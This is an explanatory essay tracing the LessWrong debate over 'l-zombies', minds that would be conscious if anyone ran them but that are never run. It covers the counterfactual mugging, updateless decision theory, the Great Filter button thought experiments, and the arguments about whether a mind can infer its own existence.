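# L-zombies: computations that are never run, and whether a mind can conclude that it exists

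## Before 2014: choosing for worlds you know are not yours

An l-zombie, short for "logical zombie", is a computation that would be a conscious human being if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. Benja Fallenstein introduced the term in February 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. If somebody did run the computation, it would say "I think, therefore I am" for the same reasons that you do. Fallenstein asked whether you can still use that sentence to conclude that you exist, and whether you should act on the conclusion.

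The puzzle belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and partly to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you exist and make the observations you do. It grew out of a 2010 argument on the same forum about whether to make sacrifices for worlds you already know are not your own.

### Computations and runs

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. The table and the starting tape determine every later step, so the tape's contents after a billion steps are a mathematical fact, like the billionth digit of pi, whether or not anyone has worked them out.

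A run is a physical process that carries out those steps at some place and over some time, in a computer, in a brain, or with pencil and paper. If a Turing machine can in principle do what a human brain does, as the people in this dispute mostly assumed, then every possible human corresponds to some machine. Some of those machines have runs, presumably including the one that corresponds to you.

People can also learn what a computation would output without running it. Anyone can see that a program for doubling whole numbers will return an even number, and people predict what their friends will order in a restaurant without reproducing their friends' brains neuron by neuron. So a computation that nobody runs can still affect the physical world if somebody predicts its output and acts on the prediction, and everything below depends on this.

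The name "l-zombie" is modelled on the p-zombie of the philosophy of mind, a physical human body with an ordinary brain that behaves normally but has no conscious experience. Most people on LessWrong think p-zombies are impossible, though some philosophers disagree. An l-zombie has no physical process at all, so someone who rejects p-zombies because they think experience comes with the right physical process can still accept l-zombies.

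### The counterfactual mugging

The argument about other worlds starts with Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imagined being that never lies and predicts people's choices very reliably. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it is asking you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

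Before the toss the sum is easy. A person who would refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. A person who would pay loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half:

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

After the toss, paying is a pure loss. The coin is already tails and the $10,000 is never coming.

Nesov's setup rules out the ordinary self-interested reasons to pay Omega. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so it is too late to sign a contract with a third party that would make paying in your interest by forfeiting $1,000 if you failed to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. A postscript adds that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all branches of the universe, so you can't count on another version of you in a parallel branch collecting the winnings.

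Commenters disagreed about whether to pay. One who defended paying asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told them they would have had $10,000 if they were the kind of person who pays. They would then wish they were that kind of person, and the only way to be that kind of person is to pay when asked. Those against paying replied that the coin has already landed, so there is no longer an even chance.

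Another commenter invented "No-mega", an equally honest being that gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. With Nesov's amounts, paying remains the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about a third. No-mega therefore makes little difference to the original problem, in which Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega is only a possibility. But it does show that a policy's value depends on which possibilities you consider and what probabilities you give them, which was the subject of the 2010 dispute.

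### Deciding without updating

The usual way to use evidence is to update. You rule out or discount the possible worlds that do not fit what you observe, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and choose using the new probabilities. If you do that in the mugging, you keep your $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page, agents using either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, are dynamically inconsistent here, meaning that their desires conflict over time. They refuse Omega when the request comes, yet would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

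Wei Dai proposed the alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it soon became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai models the decision-maker as a program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. To choose, S considers what would follow from returning Y on input X rather than something else. The first consequences are purely mathematical. Any other program that calls S on X will get Y back, and a program that never calls S can still depend on the choice if it contains something logically equivalent to S or a calculation that tracks what S does. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it. Since S is unsure which program the universe is, it considers a range of candidates and picks the output with the best expected result across all of them, using the probabilities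 it started with.

Applied to the mugging, this gives two candidate histories, one for heads and one for tails. The agent is asked to pay on tails, as in Nesov's version, rather than on heads, as in Dai's. It starts with $100. If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", the agent ends with nothing in the tails history and $10,100 in the heads history, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the agent ends with $100 in both. The difference in averages is $4,950, the figure Nesov gives.

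The heads history still counts because it contains Omega's prediction of what S does on "tails", so the output of S matters there. Ordinarily S could ignore that history, since nobody in it ever gives S the input "tails". Dai points out that ignoring irrelevant histories has the same effect as updating, without anyone setting probabilities to zero. The prediction need not be perfect: with these sums, paying has the higher expected payoff whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time, provided it is equally reliable about payers and refusers.

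UDT still makes use of evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white, and the program must state the probability that each ball drawn is red. The best rule is to give the share of red balls remaining, so after one red ball the answer drops from 1/2 to 4/9, as it would with updating. The program's output can depend on its input to any degree, but UDT never disregards what happens in a history merely because the input is incompatible with it.

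The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a February 2010 revision as UDT 1.1. In this version, the agent chooses a single policy that specifies what to do in each situation it might meet.

### Dai's button and the Great Filter

Two months later Dai applied this way of thinking to a question about extinction. We see no sign of civilizations spreading through the galaxy, and Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, reasoned that something must stop nearly all dead matter from giving rise to one that does. This filter might come early, say at the origin of life, in which case humanity is already past it, or it might come late, between our stage and expansion through the galaxy. Hanson therefore held that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are from here.

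*SIA doomsday* (Grace, March 2010) argued that the filter is probably ahead of us. Grace used the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule of anthropic reasoning under which your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Suppose 10 civilizations reach our stage if the filter is early and 1,000 if it is late. If the two cases were initially equally likely, SIA makes the late filter 100 times as likely as the early one. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted the conclusion, drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became keener on building refuges.

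Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) disputes the claim that a late Great Filter would be bad news. The post begins with a mild case in which Omega will toss a coin, either in one minute or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. You will choose the time of the toss 4 years and 364 days from now, and Omega will act on its prediction of your choice. Today you want the later toss, since it guarantees everyone five more years. Your future self, knowing it has survived so far, might be tempted to choose the early toss and regard the danger as over, which Dai thinks would be a mistake.

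In the second case, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega did nothing further. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you would press the button, Omega set the device to destroy Earth right after the press. If it landed heads and Omega had predicted that you would not press, Omega had the device destroy Earth immediately, a million years ago.

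Compared as policies, pressing and not pressing differ only if the coin lands heads. In that case, pressing means that Earth ends today, and not pressing means that it ended a million years ago. The difference is all of human history, so if you think that history was worth having, pressing is never worse and sometimes better.

The choice looks different when you are standing in front of the button. Earth is evidently still here. If you are not going to press, Omega's coin must have come up tails and you are safe. If you do press, there is a fair chance that everyone dies in the next few seconds. Most people would leave the button alone. Dai says to press it, because the problem has the same structure as the five-year case and only the dates differ.

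Dai concluded from this that if you ought to choose a late filter, it makes no sense to treat news of a late filter as worse than news of an early one. In Dai's view, people do so because they think in terms of what they themselves should expect to experience. Dai did not dispute Hanson's practical advice. Spending money to prevent late disasters can still be right, because you are choosing for all your copies, in both early-filter and late-filter universes, and more of them live in the late-filter ones.

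The objection in the comments was that we already know we exist. Late filters might be preferable from a "God-view", but the news that the biggest filters lie ahead is discouraging to people who have passed every earlier one. When Dai asked whether such discouragement is rational, Hanson answered, "Call me stuck in ordinary decision theory". He wanted information that would help him and his descendants, given what he already knew, and he thought that what he might have committed to before the universe began was not very relevant. Another commenter said that a late coin toss is better than an early one, other things being equal, but that an early toss you know came out well is better than either.

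Hanson's reply seems right about the word "news", and Dai partly conceded the point, admitting to not really knowing why we call anything good or bad news. But the reply only addresses what to hope for, and you can hope that the filter is behind you while still thinking you should press the button.

### Fallenstein's reply

Fallenstein challenged the button example itself on 11 April 2010, a week after Dai's post. Suppose that you build an AI, and Omega appears to it with a button. A million years ago, Omega calculated a digit of pi that the AI has no time to compute. What happened next depended on that digit and on a prediction Omega made without ever simulating you, the builder, as a conscious being.

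| Digit of pi | The AI would press | The AI would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Earth survives, and Omega turns the star Alpha Centauri purple | Omega destroyed Earth a million years ago |
| Odd | A doomsday device destroys the solar system now | Earth survives |

Fallenstein added the purple star after commenters found a gap in the first version, in which you might be living in the top left-hand corner. With the star added, you can tell that the digit is odd, because Earth exists and Alpha Centauri is not purple. An AI that presses the button will kill everybody for the benefit of a world in which pi has a different digit. Fallenstein asked whether you would want the AI to press the button if Omega had used the first digit of pi.

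Yet someone choosing a million years ago, without knowing the digit, would have wanted the AI to press. Humanity has an even chance of survival under either policy, but if it doesn't survive, it dies later under the policy of pressing. So if being updateless means choosing as you would have chosen at the beginning of time, you must build the AI that wipes out humanity.

Fallenstein did not think it has to mean that. On this view, the most convincing argument for UDT is about self-modification. If you expect a counterfactual mugging tomorrow and can rewrite yourself today, you should become someone who pays, because given what you know now, that is worth an expected $4,950. This gives you a good reason to pay if the coin then lands tails, but the argument only works if there was an earlier time when you had reason to make the change. You have always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple,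 so you have never had reason to turn yourself (or your AI) into a button-presser. The resulting rule is to pay only if you would once have had reason to rewrite yourself into someone who pays.

The position favors updating less than it may seem to. Fallenstein agreed that if you build the AI before you can infer the digit, you should make it press, even if the AI later works out that pressing means certain destruction. A variant of the mugging, in which entering the game costs $1 before the toss on top of the $100 due on tails, shows why. Someone who always does what looks best at the time pays the $1 and refuses the $100, but gets nothing for the $1 because Omega foresaw the refusal. Fallenstein regarded sticking to yesterday's plan as the best of a bad set of options, but that is no reason to adopt the plan of a hypothetical self from a million years ago.

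Awkwardly, two people with the same evidence and values could face the same Omega and rightly do different things, because one became updateless before learning some fact and the other afterwards. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the general pattern "Son of X", where X is whatever theory you held when you made the commitment, and notes that your commitment depends on what X would have endorsed at that time. Fallenstein accepted this dependence on timing, on the grounds that justifying UDT from an arbitrary moment is less elegant than justifying it from the big bang onwards, but more likely to win in the worlds that are still possible.

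A more damaging objection concerned the builder's inference in Fallenstein's example: "I am here and conscious, so Omega did not destroy Earth, so the digit is odd." If the digit is even and Omega predicts a refusal, Omega has to work out what the AI would do. That depends on what a builder would do after looking up, seeing an ordinary Alpha Centauri and drawing the same inference. The predicted builder is as certain as the real one that Earth survived, so the inference cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. A commenter concluded that the decision process, considered as an abstract computation, has no direct way to determine whether anything real or conscious is carrying it out.

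Fallenstein replied that Omega could use a statistical method much too coarse to count as simulating a person, so nobody in the even case would be having these thoughts. Another commenter objected that for any such shortcut, there is some possible mind it always gets wrong. That is true, but Omega only has to be fairly good at predicting you. Fallenstein admitted to having no rigorous account of the difference between a brain that somebody simulates and one that nobody does, but insisted that a decision theory should work well if there is such a difference. If there isn't, it is unclear why anyone should care whether Omega "really" destroyed the Earth.

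## 7 February 2014: "I think, therefore I am" said by a mind that is never run

Fallenstein returned to the question nearly four years later, in a post that called a brain nobody simulates an "l-zombie". The post was a reply to Dai's button argument and to Fallenstein's own objection from 2010, much of which Fallenstein now withdrew.

### The definition

In the post, an l-zombie is a Turing machine that would compute a particular human's thought processes and interactions with a simulated environment if anybody ever ran it. An l-zombie is unconscious by definition, so if a computation can be conscious without being run, it isn't an l-zombie.

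An l-zombie can exist even if nobody has written its program. A commenter asked at what point in typing out a simulated human it becomes an l-zombie, and whether the final semicolon makes the difference. Fallenstein answered that the post assumes all natural numbers exist platonically, as abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. On that assumption, every observer in a program that somebody could in principle write and run exists at least as an l-zombie.

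People who believe in p-zombies and people who believe in l-zombies both accept that physical, computable processes produce all human behavior. Those who believe in p-zombies think that experience also needs an additional factor that has no effect on behavior, while those who believe in l-zombies think that it needs the computation to be physically run.

Fallenstein was uneasy about how similar l-zombies are to p-zombies. If the mathematical process already explains why you say "I think, therefore I am", then running it seems to add nothing to the explanation, just as consciousness seems to add nothing in the p-zombie case. Fallenstein chose the name partly to draw attention to this. (The post's title also played on *Zombies! Zombies?*, an older LessWrong post about p-zombies.) But a run does at least make a physical difference, since a p-zombie moves its mouth and makes a noise, and an l-zombie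 doesn't.

Fallenstein thought there probably aren't any l-zombies, because the universe seems to be spatially infinite, in which case every physically possible human brain exists somewhere. Several other ideas in physics and cosmology support the same conclusion. But nobody can be overwhelmingly certain of it, which was one reason to consider l-zombies anyway. Fallenstein's more important reason was that they are good practice for thinking about worlds where every possible human exists but some have more measure than others, meaning that they exist to a greater degree.

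### Whether to believe that you exist

Suppose the universe is small and contains runs of only a tiny share of possible human minds. Fallenstein says that if you may not use your own experience to rule anything out, you have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because nearly all possible minds are. This treats you as something like a random draw from all possible minds, which one could dispute.

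The natural way to dispute it is to appeal to physics. Your world seems to follow fairly simple laws, and simple worlds deserve a high prior probability, so perhaps you should expect to be in a real one. Fallenstein had several replies:

- Nobody has worked out the exact laws. What we know fits the idea that they are simple, but it also fits a rival hypothesis, on which the real universe has simple laws and you are an l-zombie in some random simulation with a hodgepodge of rules. Both hypotheses make the same claim about the physical world, so simplicity can't decide between them.
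- You don't have all the evidence for the laws of physics in your head right now. You remember having seen it, and there is a possible simulation whose starting state includes those memories.
- Even if the simple laws are real, you need some reason to think that carrying them out would produce *you*. The only reason you have is that you exist, which is what you aren't allowed to use.

Fallenstein was unwilling to accept the conclusion because "I actually have conscious experiences". An l-zombie would say the same and be wrong, but this suggested a way out. If you decide to update on your experience, your l-zombie counterparts do too, and many of them wrongly conclude "I think, therefore I am". The real people who conclude this are right, so the thought is correct whenever anyone actually experiences it, which "doesn't seem like such a terrible outcome". Fallenstein provisionally endorsed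 the inference on this basis.

A toy example that is not in the post shows what kind of argument this is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible minds and only 10 of them are run. All 1,000 reason identically, so they all reach the same confidence that they are among the 10. Each mind's penalty is the square of the difference between its confidence and the truth, which is 1 for the 10 that are run and 0 for the rest.

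| Shared confidence in "I am one of the ten" | Total penalty, counting all 1,000 minds | Total penalty, counting only the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 990 | 0 |

The best confidence is 1% if everybody's errors count and 100% if only experienced errors count. The minds have the same information in both columns, so the difference comes only from the scoring.

Fallenstein's way out is a decision about whose errors matter, and it does not supply evidence that you exist. Evidence for a claim is something you would be more likely to find if the claim were true, and the thought "I think, therefore I am" occurs in all 1,000 computations, so the odds stay at 10 to 990. Appealing to the experience itself, which only the ten that are run have, does not change the odds, because any reasoning that starts from "I am having an experience" is also a computation, and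 the other 990 contain it word for word.

Some people would reject that kind of justification altogether. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that we should judge rules for updating on our own existence by epistemic standards, rather than by how well they work with a decision theory. By that standard, an l-zombie's mistake is still a mistake even though it has no consequences.

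Fallenstein's rule also risks proving too much. If 10 of 1,000 lottery tickets win and you ignore the losers' errors, then every ticket holder should be certain of having won. That is plainly a bad rule, because the losers are real people with false beliefs. Fallenstein's rule avoids this problem only if nobody is deceived when an l-zombie gets it wrong. That seems reasonable if l-zombies are possible at all, since by definition they experience nothing.

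A mind that follows the rule can also be right that it exists but wrong about physics. If two of the ten minds are running inside a computer with false memories of physics, all ten are right to say "I exist", but only eight are right to say "the laws I learned describe the real world". Fallenstein allowed for this and concluded only that you probably either live in a simulation or have learned roughly how the real world works.

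### Whether to act on it

The defence of the belief was that nothing very bad happens when l-zombies are wrong. If only things that actually happen matter morally, this is mostly also true when they act on the belief, because what an l-zombie "does" usually doesn't affect the real world. Fallenstein's exception is a new version of the counterfactual mugging.

Omega tells you that it has thrown a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads, and that the coin has landed heads. If you choose (A), Omega will create a friendly AI, meaning one that secures a good future for humanity. If you choose (B), Omega will destroy humanity. Before the throw, Omega predicted which you would choose on being told "heads". If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI after predicting (B), and destroyed humanity after predicting (A) or failing to make a confident prediction, so you gain nothing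 by choosing at random.

| What you choose when told "heads" | Heads (0.001) | Tails (0.999) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Friendly AI | Humanity destroyed | 0.001 |
| (B) | Humanity destroyed | Friendly AI | 0.999 |

If you expected to meet this Omega tomorrow, you would want to become someone who chooses (B). But once you update on hearing "heads", the tails column no longer counts, and (B) looks like killing everybody for nothing. Fallenstein later explained in a comment that the stakes are high because Nesov's version used dollars, and people might reason differently when something important depends on the answer.

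Fallenstein's case for (B) is that the l-zombies' errors are no longer harmless. If the coin lands tails, you are alive, but you never have the conversation in which Omega says "heads". The version of you that has it is an l-zombie, yet Omega's prediction of what that version would choose still determines whether humanity survives. The process that makes the choice is the same mathematical object whichever way the coin lands, so it has no evidence about the coin.

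An l-zombie's choice can also matter without a prediction. In *SUDT*, a follow-up from later that month, Fallenstein adapted a problem by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and throws the same biased coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between (H) and (T). If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks picks the side the coin landed on.

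If Omega asks you, you have excellent evidence of heads. You were a million times more likely to get the question on heads than on tails, so odds of 999 to 1 against heads become about 1,000 to 1 in favor. But if everyone acts on this evidence, humanity survives only if the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.001. If everyone answers (T), humanity survives with probability 0.999. Usually the coin lands tails and Omega picks somebody else, so the version of you that gets the question is an l-zombie. Its choice still matters, because the person Omega did pick reasons the same way and will give the same answer. Fallenstein says that updating is right here "epistemically", but that using the updated probabilities to make your decision gives the wrong result.

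One commenter replied that you might not care about worlds you don't live in, in which case you should save your own. Fallenstein agreed that somebody with those values should do so, since a decision theory takes your values as given. But Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, and reported, "I definitely don't completely stop caring."

The bargain is still odd. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the gains in a counterfactual mugging go to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes exist, and that the claim of a higher expected value depends entirely on the chooser's prior. The l-zombie argument answers part of this, because it gives the chooser a reason to be less sure that the other case is ruled out. It doesn't help with choosing the prior. If you had started out thinking the coin was biased the other way, the same reasoning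 would lead you to pick (A).

### The purple star again

So far the example is consistent with Fallenstein's 2010 position, because before the coin toss you had reason to turn yourself into someone who chooses (B). The post then returns to Alpha Centauri for a case where the two views differ. Suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star purple if the coin had landed tails. You should then choose (A) under the 2010 rule, because you have always known that the star isn't purple.

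In 2014 Fallenstein objected that this assumes you know you aren't an l-zombie. If the coin had landed tails, nobody with your memories of an ordinary star would ever have been conscious. Your decision process would still exist as a mathematical object, though, and Omega's prediction of it would still determine what happened to humanity. The process therefore can't reason "I think, therefore I am, therefore the coin landed heads, therefore I should choose (A)", because it would go through the same steps after tails. Fallenstein now accepted (B) as most likely the correct choice even here. (Problems in which you can influence whether you come into existence were the rest of the reason, and Fallenstein left those for another post.)

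Commenters had said much the same in 2010, and Fallenstein answered that Omega could predict people without simulating them. That may well be true, but it no longer helps, because prediction without simulation is how the reasoning of a mind that is never run can affect the physical world.

On 28 February Fallenstein retold the case with a sky that Omega would have turned green. The retelling is a little muddled about who the l-zombies are, and at one point describes them as versions of us who grew up under the green sky. The l-zombies that matter for the argument are people in a green-sky world who remember a blue sky, because Omega has to predict their answer.

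A later commenter, crediting the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco, argued that the analysis changes if the agent is also updateless about logical facts. The agent knows that the sky is blue but has committed to a prior that doesn't include what blue implies. It doesn't update when Omega explains how the color, the agent's choice and the payoff are connected. The commenter concluded that the agent's best policy is not to pay, because refusing changes only the situation in which Omega makes the demand, not the chance that things go well for humanity.

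This doesn't seem right for the mugging. There, you get the reward on the other side of the coin only if you are predicted to pay, so your policy does change how likely a good outcome is. The commenter's reasoning fits the red-button problem in the same post much better, because there your choice affects when Omega hands you the button but not whether humanity survives.

Not knowing what blue implies might even be a reason to pay. Suppose the amounts are Nesov's, and the agent thinks a blue sky is equally likely to accompany the side of the coin on which Omega asks for $100 and the side on which Omega gives out $10,000. If the agent has to give one answer for both arrangements, paying is worth $4,950 on average, as in the original problem. If it can give different answers, it will plan to pay only under a green sky, which it knows it will never see. But then it refuses because it has updated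 on the color of the sky, and whether it may do that is what is in dispute.

Other work on logical updatelessness also suggests that one should pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers a mugging that depends on a digit of pi, and argues that an AI that wants to stay consistent with its earlier self seems forced to keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. But the comment does touch on a real difficulty. One participant in a discussion under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* remarks that being updateless about empirical facts fits well with Platonism, while it is unclear what picture of reality would support being updateless about logic.

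Fallenstein's argument has the same weakness. It relies on your decision process existing as a mathematical object whether the coin lands heads or tails, which makes sense for a coin. But Fallenstein's 2010 example used a digit of pi, and there is no consistent mathematics in which that digit is different. So the 2014 argument is stronger against the coin version of the purple star than against the original.

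### How to feel about it

Fallenstein's advice is to choose (B) "and to be deeply sad about it", even though, by the probabilities you started with, that choice almost certainly saves humanity. The reason is that nobody would ever feel cheerful about the choice in a world where cheerfulness is appropriate. If the coin landed heads, a conscious person feels cheerful while humanity is about to die. If it landed tails, humanity is saved, but the cheerfulness belongs to an l-zombie and nobody feels it. (The post has "heads" in both cases, but the second must mean tails, since (B) saves humanity only on tails.)

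Only your feelings, not your choice, should therefore follow your updated beliefs. Fallenstein accepted that these beliefs aren't needed for deciding, since you always get the right decision without updating. The correct design for an AI would presumably use some approximation of updateless decision theory. Probabilities updated on its sensory input would be useful in many intermediate calculations, but reasoning of the form "I compute, therefore I am" would play no fundamental role. Fallenstein thought the same was true of how humans ought to decide, but still wanted a picture of what the physical world probably looks like, for its own sake.

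This also changed Fallenstein's view of the Great Filter. Dai had been right that you should press the button and let the world end now rather than a million years ago. But Fallenstein still didn't think you should be happy about it, or about news that the filter comes later than you expected.

Commenters on *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* had argued about this in 2010. One said that emotions aren't preferences, so you can care about other branches of the universe without having matching feelings about them. Another replied that something is wrong with a person who is unhappy to learn that the world has moved towards the state they prefer. Fallenstein's view avoids that objection. Someone who presses Dai's button prefers a late end to an early one but would prefer no end at all, and they learn from pressing it that there is a fair chance everyone is about to die.

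## February 2014 onward: whether being run makes a difference

Commenters raised two opposing objections to l-zombies. Some thought a computation nobody runs can't say or decide anything, so it can't be mistaken about whether it exists. Others thought running a computation makes no difference, in which case l-zombies are as impossible as p-zombies.

### Whether an l-zombie says anything

Fallenstein had written that an l-zombie would still say "I have conscious experiences" and would be wrong. A commenter called trist objected that an l-zombie can't do anything until somebody runs it, and that it then stops being an l-zombie, so whoever is speaking can't be one.

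Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who posted as Coscott, answered that pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and that a decision procedure has an output in the same way. Other commenters held that a procedure nobody runs has no output, only something that *would* be its output if it were run. A pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on will never display the sum of 6 and 9, even if it works perfectly.

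One of them also objected that Fallenstein mixed two levels of counterfactual. If nobody in a universe runs a certain program, then to find out what the program would output, you have to imagine a second universe in which somebody does run it, and there "I have conscious experiences" is true. The statement is false only if you take the words from the second universe and the lack of consciousness from the first. On this view, pi is a poor comparison, because calculating pi doesn't change its digits, whereas running a program is supposed to make it conscious.

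Garrabrant conceded that an l-zombie probably can't do anything in our world unless somebody runs it. He didn't believe in l-zombies himself, because he thought such a program is conscious whether or not anyone runs it. He was only defending the claim that we can talk about what a function returns without computing it. Another participant remarked that statisticians have done something similar for almost a century when they ask what a plot of land would have yielded with a different fertilizer.

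The charge of mixing counterfactuals seems fair about the word "wrong". If nobody runs the program, nobody asserts anything, so nobody is mistaken. But you don't need the further universe to describe the program, because it is a mathematical fact in every universe that a certain step writes "I have conscious experiences".

Suppose someone records the words "this tape is playing" on a cassette and leaves it in a drawer. The words are true whenever anyone hears them, and they mislead no one while the cassette is in the drawer. But a person who has read the script can act on the tape's contents without playing it.

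So trist's objection, if anything, makes it easier to defend believing that you exist. In the earlier example of 1,000 minds, only the ten that somebody runs would have errors to count, so full confidence scores best and nobody has to decide whose errors matter. The objection doesn't affect the argument about acting on the belief, because Omega responds to what the program would output, and both sides agree that there is a fact about what it would output.

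### Whether Omega has to run you

The argument would be weaker if Omega could find out what you would choose only by running you. The version of you that hears "heads" would then be conscious even when the coin lands tails, so the story would contain no l-zombie.

Fallenstein's reply used Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, as an example. Fallenstein was pretty sure from Yudkowsky's comments on the site that Yudkowsky would pay up in a counterfactual mugging, and Omega could reach the same conclusion without running a conscious copy of him. A commenter pointed out that those comments exist only because a conscious Yudkowsky wrote them. The answer was that this Yudkowsky had thought about the mugging but had never been in one, so the Yudkowsky facing Omega could still be an l-zombie.

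Another commenter offered a simpler case. You can't see a program's code, but you know that it has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. You guess, probably correctly, that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. It would be odd to say that you have run the program, since at most you have run your own model of it.

The opposing commenter argued that a detailed enough analysis of a program turns into running it, and illustrated this with a story about JavaScript, the programming language used on web pages. Bob insists that he has no JavaScript interpreter on his computer. He says he only has software that reads JavaScript code, works out what the result would have been if the program had run, and displays that result. Alice tells him that this is what an interpreter is. In the same way, the commenter argued, if you worked out a program's answer to every question in a conversation, you would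 have run the program. The commenter said that denying this is close to believing in p-zombies, since you would have a machine that behaves exactly like a conscious being without being one.

The commenter is right about Bob. But Bob's software has to get everything right, and Omega doesn't. Take Fallenstein's mugging with the 1-in-1,000 coin, and suppose that Omega always makes a prediction, which is correct with probability p whatever you choose. The chance that humanity survives is then:

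- 0.999 × p if you choose (B)
- 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − p) if you choose (A)

(B) is better as soon as p is above about 50.05%. Somebody who has read a few of your comments could probably manage that.

However, a crude prediction may have little to do with what you are thinking now. If Omega relies on a single remark you made ten years ago, it is hard to argue that your present reasoning determines what happens to humanity. The l-zombie argument needs a prediction that follows your reasoning closely enough for your choice to matter, but not so closely that making the prediction amounts to running you. Nobody in the thread said where predicting ends and running begins, but everyday guesses about what a friend will decide suggest that such predictions are possible.

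Even if there is no room, you should still choose (B). Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a perfect simulation of you hearing "heads" before it throws the coin. When you hear "heads", you can't tell whether you are the simulation. The coin nearly always lands tails, in which case only the simulation hears "heads", so you are almost certainly the simulation. If you choose (B), Omega will very likely save humanity. This version has no l-zombies, and people who update on everything they observe also have a reason to choose (B), if they care about humanity outside the simulation.

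### Caring more instead of existing more

Fallenstein had admitted being uneasy that running a computation seems to add nothing to the explanation of its output. One possible response is to give up the idea that computations are conscious. A short, tentative note by the LessWrong user haskallcurry does this, inferring from l-zombies that language models and other software can't be conscious. Fallenstein's definition gives this conclusion little support, since an l-zombie would be conscious if somebody ran it.

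Garrabrant and the computer scientist Paul Christiano instead gave up the idea that running a computation makes it special. Christiano commented that he would be mildly surprised if there were any "magical reality fluid" making some minds more real than others, mostly because people in a universe without it would have the same evidence for it that we have. On this view, what the physical world "actually looks like" probably depends at least partly on what you care about.

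For Christiano, the right response to the mugging also depends on whether you care about worlds in which you don't physically exist. If you don't, the copy of you on heads and the copy on tails want different things, and they can settle the conflict by bargaining, as any two people would. If you do, it isn't clear why it should matter which copy exists. Christiano didn't say what the copies would agree to. It might not be (B), because the copy that hears "heads" would give up everything it cares about, and the other copy has nothing to offer in return unless there are other games in which their positions are reversed.

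Garrabrant set out his own view in a dialogue. One of the speakers learns that a civilization has evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Somebody in that civilization has worked out the theory of a doomsday device, and others are trying to stop it. The speaker hopes they succeed, and still hopes so after learning that the results will be kept secret, and even that the simulation has been canceled, because the rule and the starting grid still determine what happens to the creatures. The hope weakens only when the speaker learns that the rule actually takes millions of bits to describe.

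Garrabrant believed that every mathematical structure exists and that none exists more than any other. Fallenstein calls this view measureless Tegmark IV, after the physicist Max Tegmark. On this view, simple worlds are no more likely than complicated ones, but Garrabrant cared more about what happens in the simple ones. To make a decision, you multiply the value of each outcome by a weight and add up the results. The sum is the same whether you call the weight a probability or a degree of caring, so Garrabrant says that the view leaves ordinary decisions unchanged.

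One commenter asked Garrabrant why, in that case, he hadn't walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. Another explained that besides wanting to win, you would have to stop caring about everything else in the worlds where you lose. Garrabrant agreed, and said he no more wanted to change his values like that than other people want to make themselves satisfied with whatever happens.

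It also seems unfair to care less about people because their physics is complicated, which the commenters called "physics racism". Wei Dai suggested that you might get the same weights by treating everybody equally. You could treat each world as an endless string of zeros and ones that some computer reads as a program. You would give half of your concern to the strings that start with 0 and half to those that start with 1, then split each half again by the second digit, and so on. If the first 10 digits specify a world, that world gets 1/1,024 of your concern, since the remaining digits can be anything. A world that needs 30 digits gets about a billionth. The simpler world counts about a million times as much, although you have treated all the strings alike. But the weights depend on which computer reads the strings, and nobody has a neutral way to choose one.

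### The voice from the sky

Fallenstein, posting as Benya, responded on 14 February in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) and accepted much of Garrabrant's view. Fallenstein thought measureless Tegmark IV was the most reasonable hypothesis about what the world is like. If it is true, a continuation of your life in which purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky is just as real as the one in which they aren't. Fallenstein agreed that you should still plan as if they won't fall, because you care more about the orderly worlds.

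You therefore probably don't live in a simple world, even if yours looks simple. Fallenstein had already pointed out that simple laws might not produce you, and the new post adds an example. If somebody had intervened in Earth's history to stop orchids from evolving, physicists there might still discover the same laws as ours and wrongly assume that those laws had produced them. Our own existence may instead be the one that required an intervention. According to Fallenstein, everybody should act as if their world is simple anyway, since that gives the best results in the simple worlds, which matter most.

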